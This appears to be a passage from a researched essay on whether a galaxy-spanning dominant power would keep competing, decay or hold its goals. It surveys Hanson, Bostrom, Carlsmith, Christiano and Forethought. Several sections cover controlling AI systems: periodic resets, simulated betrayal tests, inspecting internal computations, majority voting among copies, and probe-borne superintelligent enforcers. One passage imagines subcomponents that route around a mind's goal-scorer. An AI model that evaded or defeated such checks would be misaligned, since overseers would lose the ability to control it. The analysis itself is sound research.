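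Finally, a fast weapon might fly straight through the border to a target deep inside, because most of the space between galaxies is empty. Every settlement would then need its own guards, and the resources needed for defence would grow with the territory's volume instead of its surface area. The power may still have enough resources for this. If guarding each star system took 1 per cent of its output, the whole power would spend 1 per cent of its output on guards, which is less than the armed border would take. The border calculation is most useful when defence works but would take too many resources to put everywhere.

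A small power gains much less from having an interior. If its radius were 20 million light years, seven eighths of its territory would be within 10 million light years of the border. This gives it another reason to expand before it spends, and to start spending in the middle.

### Each new meeting

The problem of competition returns every time civilisations from two different planets meet, a point Assadi credits to the researcher Lukas Finnveden. A power might spend a billion years making its own region safe for people who value play and art, then meet a neighbour that never did so. The two would have to agree on a border, hold one by force, or form a joint government strong enough to count as a singleton over both territories. That government could then meet a third civilisation.

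Hanson and colleagues made no assumption about what happens at these meetings, and noted that the two sides might fight or keep a peaceful border. In their model, territories fill all of space, so most civilisations would have several neighbours and meet them at different times. An agreement with one neighbour might be hard to enforce across a territory so large that news takes a billion years to reach its centre. For the same reason, Sandberg warned that groups that spread out before agreeing on good rules could waste a great deal.

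Meetings with aliens would stop once the expansion of the universe had cut clusters of galaxies off from one another, which Sandberg expects in about 100 billion years. He also cites an estimate that using resources too early, instead of waiting for a much colder universe, could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10³⁰. A power that could hold its territory until its cluster was cut off could then stop arming against the others, and would still have most of its useful time ahead of it. A power that expected to lose a war before then would do better to use its stars early, even though they would achieve far less.

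## Defection and decay from within

A power can also create its own rivals. It works through colonies, agencies and copies of its own software, each of which controls some of its resources. If some of them outgrow the others or begin to pursue goals of their own, competition can restart within the power even though it has no rivals outside. Bostrom accepts this, and writes that to be sure of lasting, a singleton must also run its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise. This takes resources that the singleton could otherwise spend on what it values, and if it fails, somebody else will decide how to use the resources that remain.

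### Why careless successors might win

An agent that loves hard work will usually end up richer than one that loves the beach. But the beach-lover can work just as hard now and go to the beach later, which seems to cancel this advantage.

An agent can put off spending on what it values until later only if whoever holds the resources then still shares its values. A growing agent copies itself, founds colonies and designs better versions of itself, and any of these successors may turn out to have different values. Such unintended change is called value drift. Checking successors takes time and resources, and the agent may have to reject a promising design because it can't be sure what values the new version would have. An agent that doesn't mind which successor has power can skip most of these checks, so it grows faster.

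Suppose two lineages start with equal resources, and each could grow by 2 per cent a year. The careful lineage uses a tenth of its investment to check that its members keep their original values, so it grows by 1.8 per cent and never drifts. The careless one grows by the full 2 per cent, but each year 0.5 per cent of its members come to want something else. After 1,000 years, the careful lineage has about 20 times as many resources serving its original values as the careless one does, so the checks were worthwhile for anyone who cares about those values. But the careless lineage is about seven times richer in total, so most of the world's resources belong to its descendants.

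People already face a mild version of this choice. Some donors give their money away while they are young because they fear they will care less later. Some devout believers avoid learning things that might shake their faith. Both protect their values by giving up a chance to become richer or better informed. Many countries that sent out settlers eventually lost their colonies, but some of those colonies became very powerful and spread the parent country's influence further than it could have alone.

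The competing parts can be much smaller than colonies. In a single mind, a habit of taking big risks may grow stronger each time it succeeds, until it changes what the person wants.

An agent whose successors are nothing like it leaves no lineage, so selection should favour a middle level of care in making successors. That level is probably lowest near unclaimed resources, where whoever arrives first gains most. Once every resource has an owner, the average lineage can only maintain its size, and speed is worth less.

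Unlike a group of rivals, a singleton can require the same checks of everyone, or tax away whatever the careless gain by skipping them, much as Bostrom would tax fitness-maximisers. The argument therefore applies to a singleton only if some of its parts can evade the rules, or if the rules themselves do harm.

### Decay without competition

Rules that suppress internal competition would do harm if competition also keeps a power functioning. A singleton that suppressed all of it might slowly decay until it collapsed.

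In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson compares systems that decay with systems that renew themselves. Animals age and die, while the biosphere keeps accumulating innovations. As programmers patch a large program, its parts come to depend on one another in so many ways that it becomes too hard to change, and eventually someone writes a new one from scratch. Legal codes become tangled similarly. Old firms are no more likely to die than young ones, but they grow more slowly. Industries keep innovating when many firms compete, but innovate less when very few dominate. Hanson also cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues that found premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. He leaves open which group a world government would belong to.

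Most of Hanson's examples of renewal involve rivals replacing whatever has decayed. In a singleton, any renewal has to come from its own parts.

A world power without rivals, or singleton, might be able to counter internal decay deliberately. The emperor Justinian had officials restructure and simplify Roman law, and his code later spread across Europe. Hanson wonders whether it would be enough to keep a world government simple and modular, with few links between its parts. One of his readers suggested that a system that controls its parts too tightly can only fail all at once, while a looser one can lose a part and have others take over its work. A singleton could also let firms compete for customers and politicians for votes. Assadi notes that such competition is compatible with a chosen future if somebody set it up for a purpose. Because the singleton writes the rules, the competition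 also needn't reward agents that only grow.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay predicting that selection will favour intelligence as a goal, argues that a power that has defeated its rivals still has to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully model. A related 2026 argument uses the word "Lonelyton" for a power that controls its whole domain but isn't guaranteed to last for ever. By this definition, Rome, the Mongol khanate and the British Empire were Lonelytons in the smaller worlds of their time, and none of them escaped selection. Britain was inventive enough to help start the Industrial Revolution, but then it stagnated and its empire broke up into parts that went on competing without it. According to the argument, a larger Lonelyton would also have to keep improving or fall apart.

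The historical examples are weak evidence about a power with no outside rivals, because all these empires had them. Rome fought Persia for centuries, and Britain competed with France, Germany and the United States even at its height. The Aztec Empire, another supposed Lonelyton, fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies. Even if the argument is right, a singleton would need to invest only enough to stay in working order, which could be far less than a rival of equal strength would force it to invest.

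### Enforcing rules across a galaxy

A more basic problem is that a singleton that settles a galaxy would learn what its distant colonies were doing only thousands of years later. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years wide. Suppose the government sits at the centre and a colony at the edge starts sending out ships without permission. The news takes 50,000 years to reach the government, and a fleet travelling at almost the speed of light takes another 50,000 years to arrive. If the rebels spread at a tenth of the speed of light, by then they will have settled systems up to 10,000 light years from where they started. A colony that sends a question to the opposite edge of the galaxy would wait 200,000 years for the answer.

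Garrisons would shorten the delay. If loyal forces were never more than 50 light years away, they could arrive about a century after an offence. But a garrison at the edge of the galaxy would be as far from the capital as the colonists it guards. Its commander may see little reason to follow orders that are 50,000 years old, so the government would have to worry about the garrison's loyalty too.

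In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson adds that distant colonists can't take part in government as equals without slowing it down enormously. He also points out that one lasting failure can undo all the successes if it produces descendants who expand without limit. If a power has 100 billion colonies, and each has a one in a billion chance of ever producing such descendants, it should expect about 100 failures. To keep the chance of any failure below 1 per cent, it would have to reduce the chance for each colony to about one in 10 trillion.

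### Loyalty that travels with the colonists

Bostrom considers preventing defection "at root a technical problem". A singleton could give its colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One law would require them to ensure that their descendants share this desire. Another would require stricter verification as technology improves, so that the chance of defection approaches zero. The singleton could also delay large-scale colonisation until it knew how to do all this.

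The faster the colonies multiply, the faster the chance of defection per colony has to fall. If every colony founds two more, the number of new colonies doubles in each generation, so the chance has to more than halve each time. Suppose it starts at one in a million and falls to a third of its previous value in each generation. The expected number of defections is then at most three in a million, however many generations there are. If the chance stayed at one in a million, the power should expect its first defection within about 20 generations.

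A world power without rivals should easily be able to prevent simple copying errors. Bostrom suggests using error-correcting codes and encrypting the instructions of self-copying machines so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the machine. An upload could compare a copy with the original several times before running it.

Growth and learning are harder to control. Two mental modules that behave well separately may be unpredictable when combined, and a new ability or idea may change what an agent cares about. Bostrom doubts that even an advanced civilisation could predict all these effects. To rule them out, it might have to ban enhancement, experiments and social change, and he thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would already be glad to give up leisure and make as many copies of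 themselves as possible.

He therefore treats preventing dangerous variants as a supplement to taxes and subsidies. For agents that want to change themselves, he suggests "safety pacts", in which the agent first gives someone it trusts the power to reverse the change. An upload could appoint a copy of itself to wait for a set period and undo the change if the new version had become something the old one would have rejected. This works only as long as the new version isn't strong or clever enough to stop its overseer.

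Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent enforcer, so that preventing abuses wouldn't depend on the colonists' loyalty. The enforcer would stay stronger than anyone else in the colony. It would stop the inhabitants from sending out probes without a copy of itself, seizing other people's star systems, burning resources in a race, creating suffering on a vast scale, or experimenting with anything that could destroy the universe. Otherwise they could govern themselves as they liked. Because the enforcer would already be there, it could prevent an offence instead of punishing it thousands of years later.

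Bostrom's colonists and Forethought's enforcers share a weakness, since both depend on a mind that keeps its goals for as long as the colony exists.

### How a machine institution could keep its goals

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that a dominant institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They focus on whether this is feasible and say little about whether anyone would want it.

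Governments have been unstable in the past for several reasons. Some fell to foreign invaders, and others lost confidence when they saw that people abroad were richer and happier. Leaders died and their successors disagreed with them. New technologies favoured new values, as farming favoured hierarchy. Soldiers and officials joined coups, or stood aside and let them happen. A world power has no foreigners to worry about, and one that used AI for all its essential work wouldn't have ageing leaders or need the support of soldiers who might change sides.

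To preserve its goals, the institution would store whole minds instead of written laws. These could be emulations of its founders, or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with them. The institution could ask a stored mind what it thinks about a new technology, which readers of the Bible can't do with its writers. Copies on different continents, and later on different planets, would protect the stored minds from local disasters.

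A mind that never learned anything would be safe from drift but of little use. AI systems have to learn about the world in order to act in it, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that learning might change their values, as it does in humans. They suggest several safeguards:

- When a difficult question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of a stored mind and tells it only what it needs to know. It can brief several copies in different ways and have them compare their conclusions.
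- It regularly resets ordinary workers to a state that it has already tested. Some work takes too long for this, such as research, so less experienced copies supervise the researcher and approve each new design.
- It puts AI systems in simulated emergencies where they could betray it, and inspects their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.
- For important decisions it asks many systems with slightly different backgrounds and follows the majority.

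Voting is very effective against random errors. Suppose that five copies answer a question, and each has a 0.001 chance of having become corrupted since the last check. The majority is wrong only if at least three are corrupted, and the chance of this is about

10 × 0.001³ = 10⁻⁸,

because there are ten ways to choose three copies out of five. That is one in 100 million. The table shows how many times the majority would fail in a billion years if the institution held a vote every day and replaced any corrupted copies afterwards.

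| Copies voting | Chance of failure per vote | Expected failures in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 365 million |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 1.1 million |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 3,600 |
| 11 | 5 in 10¹⁶ | 0.0002 |

Five copies would fail about once every 270,000 years, which may be too often for a galactic power. Eleven would probably never fail, even though the individual copies are no more reliable.

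Colonies too far apart to communicate could each use this method separately. If two of them later met and had developed different ways of pursuing the same goal, they could resolve the difference by a procedure both had carried since they left home.

Hanson is sceptical of predictions like this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to a similar argument by the philosopher William MacAskill, he pointed out that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it still degrades over time. Hanson also doubts that AI designers can keep a system's values in a separate module that learning doesn't change.

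His examples show that long life isn't enough, but they are weaker evidence against an institution that resists change. A firm consists of people with their own goals, and it can't reset its managers to the state they were in when they joined. Forethought's 2023 paper also doesn't depend on a separate module for values, since most of its safeguards are for minds that lack one. But it assumes that people can build AI systems that share a chosen goal. The paper treats this as an unsolved problem and warns that failing to solve it could leave AI systems with other goals in charge.

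Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about preserving information and resisting disasters and rebels. They are less sure about drift, because they can't show they have found every possible source. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

### Errors that all copies share

The voting calculation assumes that the copies go wrong independently. Identical minds share the same weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one of them may mislead them all.

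A civilisation that wants to create as much happiness as possible could waste its resources even if nobody rebelled and no stored file changed. One of its AI systems might find what looks like a proof that a new kind of mind would be twice as happy for the same energy. If the proof contained a subtle mistake and every AI system in the civilisation had the same blind spot, eleven copies could check the proof and all approve it. The civilisation would then convert its galaxies into minds that might feel nothing at all.

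If a shared error of this sort has a one in a million chance of affecting any given vote, the chance of failure is at least one in a million, however many copies vote. With daily votes, the first failure would come after about 2,700 years on average. Briefing the copies differently would help only if some of the briefings prevented the error.

The institution could use minds with different designs, which might have different blind spots. Forethought considers this in its nightwatchman proposal because a single bug shared by every enforcer would put all the colonies at risk. But using more designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault, ten designs have nearly a 10 per cent chance of including a faulty one. Using several designs would still be an improvement if a faulty enforcer could ruin only its own colony, but it would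 be worse if a single rogue colony could destroy everything.

A colony could avoid much of this trade-off by carrying three different designs and letting any two overrule the third. If each had a 1 per cent chance of a fault, and the faults were independent, the chance that at least two were faulty would be about 1 in 3,400. But designers who all misunderstood happiness might build three very different machines that made the same mistake.

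Forethought's 2023 paper describes more drastic remedies. If an argument keeps causing trouble, the institution could train simple systems to recognise it and keep it away from everyone else. It could also stop all reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy. As a last resort, it could halt technological and social change as well. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention these options to show that stability is possible, but they hope that few institutions would refuse to examine their values.

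Such a ban might be hard to carry out. To block every misleading argument, a filter would have to detect errors that its builders can't see. Banning philosophy but not technology might not work either, since engineers sometimes have to answer philosophical questions, such as whether a new kind of mind can suffer. The ban would also preserve any mistake the founders had already made. If they were wrong about which minds can be happy, even a perfectly stable civilisation could waste its resources for a trillion years.

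### What control costs

Control may require only modest resources. Keeping five copies of a file at each of five sites takes 25 times as much storage, but an institution would have to do this only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its judges. If these made up a millionth of its data, its total storage would grow by only about 0.002 per cent.

Watching people would take more resources. As an extreme case, Forethought's 2023 paper considers one loyal AI system watching each person. At 2022 prices, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost around 10 dollars an hour, or about 88,000 dollars a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the yearly price would fall to about 2,400 dollars after 20 years. A society with far more AI systems than people could easily afford this.

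According to the paper, a dominant institution probably wouldn't need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival force, or leaving for parts of space that it didn't yet control. Preventing departures would matter less once it had claimed everything within reach, because rebels would have no empty star systems to settle. It could also become stable gradually. It might at first secure itself for a few decades and use that time to learn how to last for centuries. So keeping people loyal could take up most of its output early on and very little later.

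Control would take away some of people's freedom. The nightwatchmen might have to monitor every large industrial site in every star system and audit what people do with their computers. For people who value privacy or self-government for its own sake, such surveillance makes the future worse even if the nightwatchmen never interfere. A universal code that proved too strict could also block moral progress for as long as it lasted. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would stick to a narrow set of rules. It suggests that they could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies. Most lives might come after that, in which case only a small fraction of all lives would be under surveillance. However, nobody could then stop cruelty within a single galaxy.

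A central power might find all this too difficult and not let anyone leave. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson imagines a world government that has brought economic competition, population growth and value drift under control. Independent colonies could undo these achievements, outcompete industries at home and lower the standing of the rulers. The government might therefore ban interstellar colonisation beyond the distance it could manage. Hanson thinks many people would support a ban because they already want stronger government to deal with large problems.

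A ban on settling other solar systems would make control much easier but leave far fewer resources to spend. A power that stayed in one solar system could spend at most the output of one star on what it valued, while one that settled the Milky Way's 100 billion stars could use 99 per cent of their output on control and still have a billion stars' worth left. The ban is therefore a terrible choice for a power that wants as many happy lives as possible, though it may be reasonable for one that only wants good lives for a fixed population.

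It might also suit rulers who mainly want to stay in power. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about governments that use futarchy, a system he favours in which betting markets predict which policies would best achieve a chosen goal. Existing forms of government seem to him too incompetent to hold a whole world together for long, but a futarchy might manage it. If its goal were to preserve itself as long as possible while keeping residents happy, it could be very good at preventing rivals from arising, even as cultural drift slowly shrank its comfortable population towards extinction.

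A power that stayed at home would also be weak if it ever met aliens who had expanded, but Hanson expects its rulers to give more weight to their immediate problems.

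## Whether the winner would want anything besides more power

A power that has outlasted its rivals still has the goals it had while competing with them. If it wanted growth only as a way to get something else, it can now pursue that instead. But if competition has left it wanting growth for its own sake, it will keep growing even though nobody is forcing it to.

### Wanting power as a means or as an end

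Carlsmith's 2025 talk compares a paperclip maximiser with a power-maximiser, an agent that wants growth for its own sake. Both would seize as many galaxies as they could, but only the power-maximiser would be glad to burn them.

Two paperclip maximisers in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, because they could turn the spared resources into paperclips. Carlsmith's power-maximisers enjoy building weapons, so an offer to disarm would not appeal to them, and he compares cooperating with one to cooperating with a leopard.

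Real agents would probably fall between a paperclip maximiser and a power-maximiser. One of Carlsmith's questioners pointed out that the first power-maximisers, the ones people would have to deal with, would be only half "locusts". Carlsmith answered that competition would still push agents towards the extreme. He also mentioned the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that capitalism already tends towards the pursuit of power for its own sake.

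### How a means becomes an end

Evolution favoured a taste for sweet food because it led our ancestors to ripe fruit, which kept them alive. They didn't need to know anything about calories, because they liked sweet food for its own sake. Most people still do, and they want sugar even when they have already eaten too much.

A desire for power for its own sake could arise in the same way, because an agent with that desire doesn't have to work out whether more power still serves some other goal. An agent that wants power only as a means has to keep working this out, and it may get the answer wrong or stop too early.

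*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* adds another possible disadvantage of wanting something besides power. "Paperclip" is a human concept for a piece of bent wire. An agent whose understanding of physics keeps changing has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip in its new terms, while its rivals aim directly at energy and computing power. The disadvantage is probably small for paperclips, which are easy to describe, but it could be much larger for happiness or justice.

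The change could also happen inside a single mind. One commenter on the essay imagined a mind in which a simple component scores possible futures by how many paperclips they contain, while other components do the planning. If the planners keep getting smarter and the scorer doesn't, the planners may develop drives of their own and find ways around the scorer. The original goal would still exist in the mind but would no longer control what the mind did.

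How far such changes spread depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose agents who want power for its own sake start with one millionth of all resources, and their holdings grow slightly faster in each generation than everyone else's. The table shows the share they would hold when the competition ended.

| Advantage per generation | After 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
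| 0.1% | 1.1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 2% |
| 1% | 2.7 in a million | 2% | Nearly everything |
| 10% | 1.4% | Nearly everything | Nearly everything |

With an advantage of 1 per cent, they would hold half of all resources after about 1,400 generations. That is about 40,000 years for humans, but less than four years for software that copies itself once a day. A singleton that formed within a few human generations would therefore probably have much the same goals as its founders, while one that emerged from a long contest between self-copying machines might have very different goals.

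But selection doesn't have to produce a desire for power in general. As Bostrom's example of sperm donors shows, evolution left humans wanting sex and company rather than as many descendants as possible. A long contest for power might similarly leave its winner liking exploration, clever tricks and defeating opponents. Once it had no real opponents, it might satisfy those tastes with games such as chess.

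### Whether any agent can copy the winning strategy

Competition can favour a desire for power only if that desire helps an agent compete. The strategy-stealing assumption implies that it doesn't help much, because an agent with a different goal can copy any strategy that works.

The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts a player. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and follow the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

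In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to competition between humans and AI systems with goals that humans don't share. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence. This influence must be flexible, meaning they can later use it for whatever they decide they want.

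If agents with any goals could match every move that power-maximisers made, competition would hardly affect which goals survived. Groups that wanted to create happy lives and began with 60 per cent of all resources would end up with about 60 per cent. Shulman argues in the same way that his Eudaimonians could keep up with the Locusts.

Carlsmith thinks the assumption "may well be false in important ways". Apart from the advantage that power-maximisers might gain by burning resources nobody else would want to burn, and the savings open to agents that tolerate value drift, he gives several examples:

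- *Moral rules.* Some agents refuse to lie, cheat or steal, and their rivals may not.
- *Harmful methods.* The most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An agent that cares about these things could copy the strategy only by causing what it wants to prevent. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith considers this too little evidence to show that nothing harsher would beat them.
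- *Dependants.* An agent that has to protect fragile biological humans has a weakness that its rivals lack.
- *Persuasion.* Some values may be easier to spread than others, whatever their merits.
- *Lack of reflection.* An agent that never stops to ask whether its strategy is wrong may win, even if it would have regretted the strategy on reflection.

A commenter on the talk gave the related example of a race to launch the first space probes, in which groups that want to think about how to use space before setting off will start late. The commenter also pointed out that vacuum decay, if anyone could trigger it, might let an agent with very few resources destroy everything. A rich agent that wanted the universe to continue couldn't protect itself by copying that strategy.

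Commenting on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai wrote that human competitors may be unable to copy a plan that is too subtle for them to understand. Many people also care more about the near future than the distant one, so they may use up resources that a patient rival would save. Christiano considered this a one-time advantage for the patient rival, but Wei Dai replied that it could still deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an AI system with other goals because it seemed sensible at the time.

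Most of these failures would give the winner fewer scruples without making it want power for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser that lies, exploits others and never reflects still wants paperclips, and will make them once it is safe. Only two of the mechanisms directly favour a desire for power. One is that an agent can gain by burning resources that nobody else would burn, and the other is that useful means tend to become ends.

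Carlsmith also admits to being "a little cheat-sy" in choosing which opponent to consider. Some possible set of values probably has an advantage over one's own, but the most dangerous set may never arise in an actual contest. He also doesn't think competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since the winner may depend as much on the environment as on the competitors' values. A shark, for example, beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

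### What remains after the last rival

Once a singleton has formed and prevented competition among its parts, a desire for power no longer helps anyone to win, but nothing removes the desire. If the singleton can preserve its goals, for example by having many copies of a stored mind vote, it may keep wanting power for as long as it exists.

A power that wanted only to grow would consider it a mistake to give up that desire, even if it noticed that it had acquired the desire only because of an old contest. Without the desire it would grow less, and it would have no other goal to weigh against growth. People sometimes want to lose a desire because it conflicts with other things they want. A smoker, for example, may want to stop wanting cigarettes in order to stay healthy.

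A power with several goals might change more. Suppose that it cares about growth with a weight of *w* and about something else, such as art, with a weight of 1 − *w*, and that both have the kind of diminishing returns in which each doubling is worth the same. If it uses *I* on growth and *S* on art, it maximises

*w* ln *I* + (1 − *w*) ln *S*,

which means using exactly a share *w* of its resources on growth. A power that cared about growth and art equally would put half of its resources into art. But if every additional unit of growth or art were worth as much as the one before, the power would use everything on whichever had the greater weight. It would then spend nothing on art even if *w* were only 51 per cent. (This treats growth purely as an end. If it also paid for more art later, the power would have the additional reasons to wait that any other investor has.)

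A desire for power can also be a desire to be stronger than everyone else. A singleton already is, so it only needs to remain so. It might suppress every possible challenger but have little interest in settling another galaxy. It could then spend freely on other things, unless it came to see prosperous subjects as a threat.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition before power-maximisers become strong, because victory doesn't correct the winner's goals. These could include bans on creating power-maximisers, or limits on reproduction, military power and settling space. He finds such limits frightening too, and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Whoever enforces the limits has to be very powerful, and may become the singleton whose goals everyone else has to live with.

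### Intelligence for its own sake

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that selection will favour agents that value intelligence itself, so the winner would want something more specific than power.

The essay responds to the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes the weak form, that agents with any such combination can exist, from the strong form, that creating such an agent is no harder than pursuing its goal. In its example, an alien offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake needn't have any either.

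The essay allows that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist but argues that one would be unlikely to win a long competition. A claw or a shell helps an animal in one way of life, whereas intelligence helps an agent adapt to almost any and improve its own ability to adapt. Agents that keep investing in intelligence should therefore overtake agents that stop to make copies of a fixed product. As agents come to value means as ends in themselves, they should value intelligence most, because it improves all their other means.

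The essay's evidence comes partly from human history. People inherited drives to explore nearby land and gain status, but those drives now lead them to build particle colliders, go to Antarctica and ruin their lives over chess. The range of things they pursued grew as they understood more. The essay infers that a very intelligent machine wouldn't stay attached to a narrow goal from its training either, and so wouldn't turn the stars into paperclips when it could use them to gain "higher capacity for spending stars".

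A power like this would be very close to a power-maximiser. If it always used its resources to gain more power, it would never spend them on anything else. It might also enjoy thinking, in which case running a galaxy-sized computer that did nothing but mathematics would count as spending on what it values. As one commenter pointed out, there are endlessly many kinds of mathematics to explore, so even a power that wanted only more intelligence would have to choose between very different futures.

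Other commenters thought the essay had misread the thesis. One argued that even the strong form of the thesis concerns what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build in a universe without competitors, and doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition. On this reading, the thesis could be true even if the essay is right about selection.

Another commenter doubted that selection favours intelligence without limit. Thinking uses energy, and selection removes abilities whose benefits don't justify the energy they use. Selection has favoured more intelligence in the past because it opened up new sources of energy, but there may be none left to find once technology is fully developed. The best competitor might then be a fairly simple probe that copies itself and consumes whatever it reaches. Defenders of the essay replied that humans, the animals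 that think the most, control most of the Earth's resources, and that space wars would also require good strategy. Simple probes may not be enough against a clever enemy, but a singleton has no such enemy, so this reply doesn't show that it would want more intelligence than its other problems require.

The essay also says that it would be odd for a machine clever enough to conquer the world not to notice that its goal was an accident of training. One reader predicted the obvious response, that the machine would notice and not care. People know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and they love their children anyway. To show that a machine would abandon its goal, one has to show that the goal conflicts with something else the machine wants, or that agents with other goals would defeat the machine first.

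A paperclip maximiser could also value intelligence only as a means. It could spend nearly all its history making itself smarter and switch to making paperclips near the end, as in the simple investment model. The essay replies that behaving this way for a while isn't enough, because the agent's motives also have to survive repeated changes in how it understands the world. This is hard for a machine that rewrites itself often, but it might be manageable for one that regularly checks new versions against an old copy.

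The singleton objection, which the essay's author calls "the real crux", is that a machine with a foolish goal only has to win once and then stop anyone else from competing. The author replies that even a lone power must keep improving or fall apart (the Lonelyton argument), but this shows only that it would need intelligence, which it could pursue as a means to its goal. The author grants that the argument would be much less comforting if a singleton locked in a narrow goal before selection had time to act.

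### Managers protected from takeovers

Nobody has observed a world power without rivals, but economists have studied company managers, who usually compete for promotion for years, after the threat of hostile takeovers declined. In a hostile takeover, an outsider buys a badly run firm against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Many managers in the United States used to fear this. Several economists have proposed that managers who don't have to worry about their shareholders will make the firm larger than is profitable because they enjoy running something big.

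Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, tested this using laws that 30 states passed between 1985 and 1991. The laws restricted mergers and asset sales between a firm and anyone who had bought a large share of it, usually for three to five years, unless the firm's board had approved in advance. Raiders often paid for takeovers by selling parts of the firm, so the laws made hostile bids much harder to finance.

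Each law applied to firms incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by a firm incorporated in California. Delaware's 1988 law protected only the first firm's managers, but a recession in New York would have affected both factories. The data included about 224,000 yearly observations of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

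Managers who gained protection didn't generally expand their firms. They paid production workers about 1 per cent more and white-collar workers about 4 per cent more. The chance of a firm closing or selling a given plant in a given year fell by roughly 2 percentage points, from an average of about 9 per cent. The rate at which firms built or bought plants also fell by roughly 2 points, from about 6.5 per cent. These two declines largely cancelled out, so the size of firms didn't change significantly. Productivity and profits fell.

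Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that most managers preferred what the economist John Hicks called a "quiet life". Managers who close a plant have to lay people off and argue with unions, and those who open one have to find a good project and perhaps upset colleagues. Paying higher wages may have helped them avoid conflict with workers. The only sign of empire building was at head offices and similar sites, where employment rose by roughly a tenth.

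Later researchers have questioned whether the laws had these effects. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, pointed out that many of the firms had strong protection under older state laws until the Supreme Court struck down one of those laws in 1982, so the years before the new laws were a poor baseline for firms without protection. Many firms also had their own defences, and some had lobbied for the laws that covered them.

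When Karpoff and Wittry took these facts into account, the laws no longer had a significant effect on four of seven outcomes from earlier research, which included profitability, investment and debt. They did not retest wages or plant openings in this exercise. They still thought researchers could learn something from such laws if they allowed for the legal background.

Baker (2023), however, found little evidence in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* that antitakeover laws reliably changed what firms did. He used newer statistical methods designed for laws that take effect at different times. One explanation is that managers already had a stronger defence, the "poison pill", which lets a firm issue rights that dilute a hostile buyer's stake. A board can usually adopt one when a bid arrives, so even a firm without one in place has some protection.

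These criticisms make the case for the quiet life much weaker, but they don't make empire building more likely. If the laws barely changed managers' sense of safety, the study can't show much about what managers want when they are safe.

Even if the original results are right, they describe the average manager. Bertrand and Mullainathan mention earlier research in which investors reacted worst to acquisitions by managers who owned little of their own firms. They suggest that managers who like building empires are overrepresented in studies of acquisitions. A contest for world power has one winner, who may be more like those managers than the average one.

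Managers are also poor substitutes for a singleton because they get tired, retire, and can't copy themselves. A manager who avoids opening a plant may dislike the work, but a machine that wanted to grow might not mind the effort. Protected managers still have customers, competitors and shareholders, so they have lost only one source of pressure. The study is therefore somewhat relevant to a human ruler or committee that has become secure, but hardly relevant to a machine whose goals were shaped by a long contest.

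### Military spending after the Cold War

Another comparison is with governments. The United States spent about 6 per cent of its GDP on defence in the mid-1980s and about 5 per cent in 1990. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and by the end of the decade the United States was spending about 3 per cent. The American economy grew by roughly half between the mid-1980s and the end of the 1990s, so inflation-adjusted defence spending fell by only about a quarter.

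When its main rival disappeared, the United States cut its military spending and let other uses take a larger share of its income. One would expect this of a country that wanted weapons mainly as a means to other ends. A country that sought to maximise its power would have had no reason to make the cut, and might have used the opportunity to expand faster.

But the United States kept the most expensive armed forces in the world after the Cold War, and its defence spending rose again after the terrorist attacks of 2001, to more than 4 per cent of GDP by 2010. Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons, so some of this spending protected against a real danger. Defence spending had also begun to fall before 1991, when concern about the budget deficit was already putting pressure on it. The figures don't show how much a government with no possible enemies would have spent.

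An elected government also gets goals from its voters, who want pensions, hospitals and lower taxes, and can remove leaders who offer only more weapons. A world republic that kept such elections might cut its armed forces under this pressure. A dictator wouldn't face it, and neither would a machine that had won by pursuing only growth.

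## Whether humans would value what the resources are spent on

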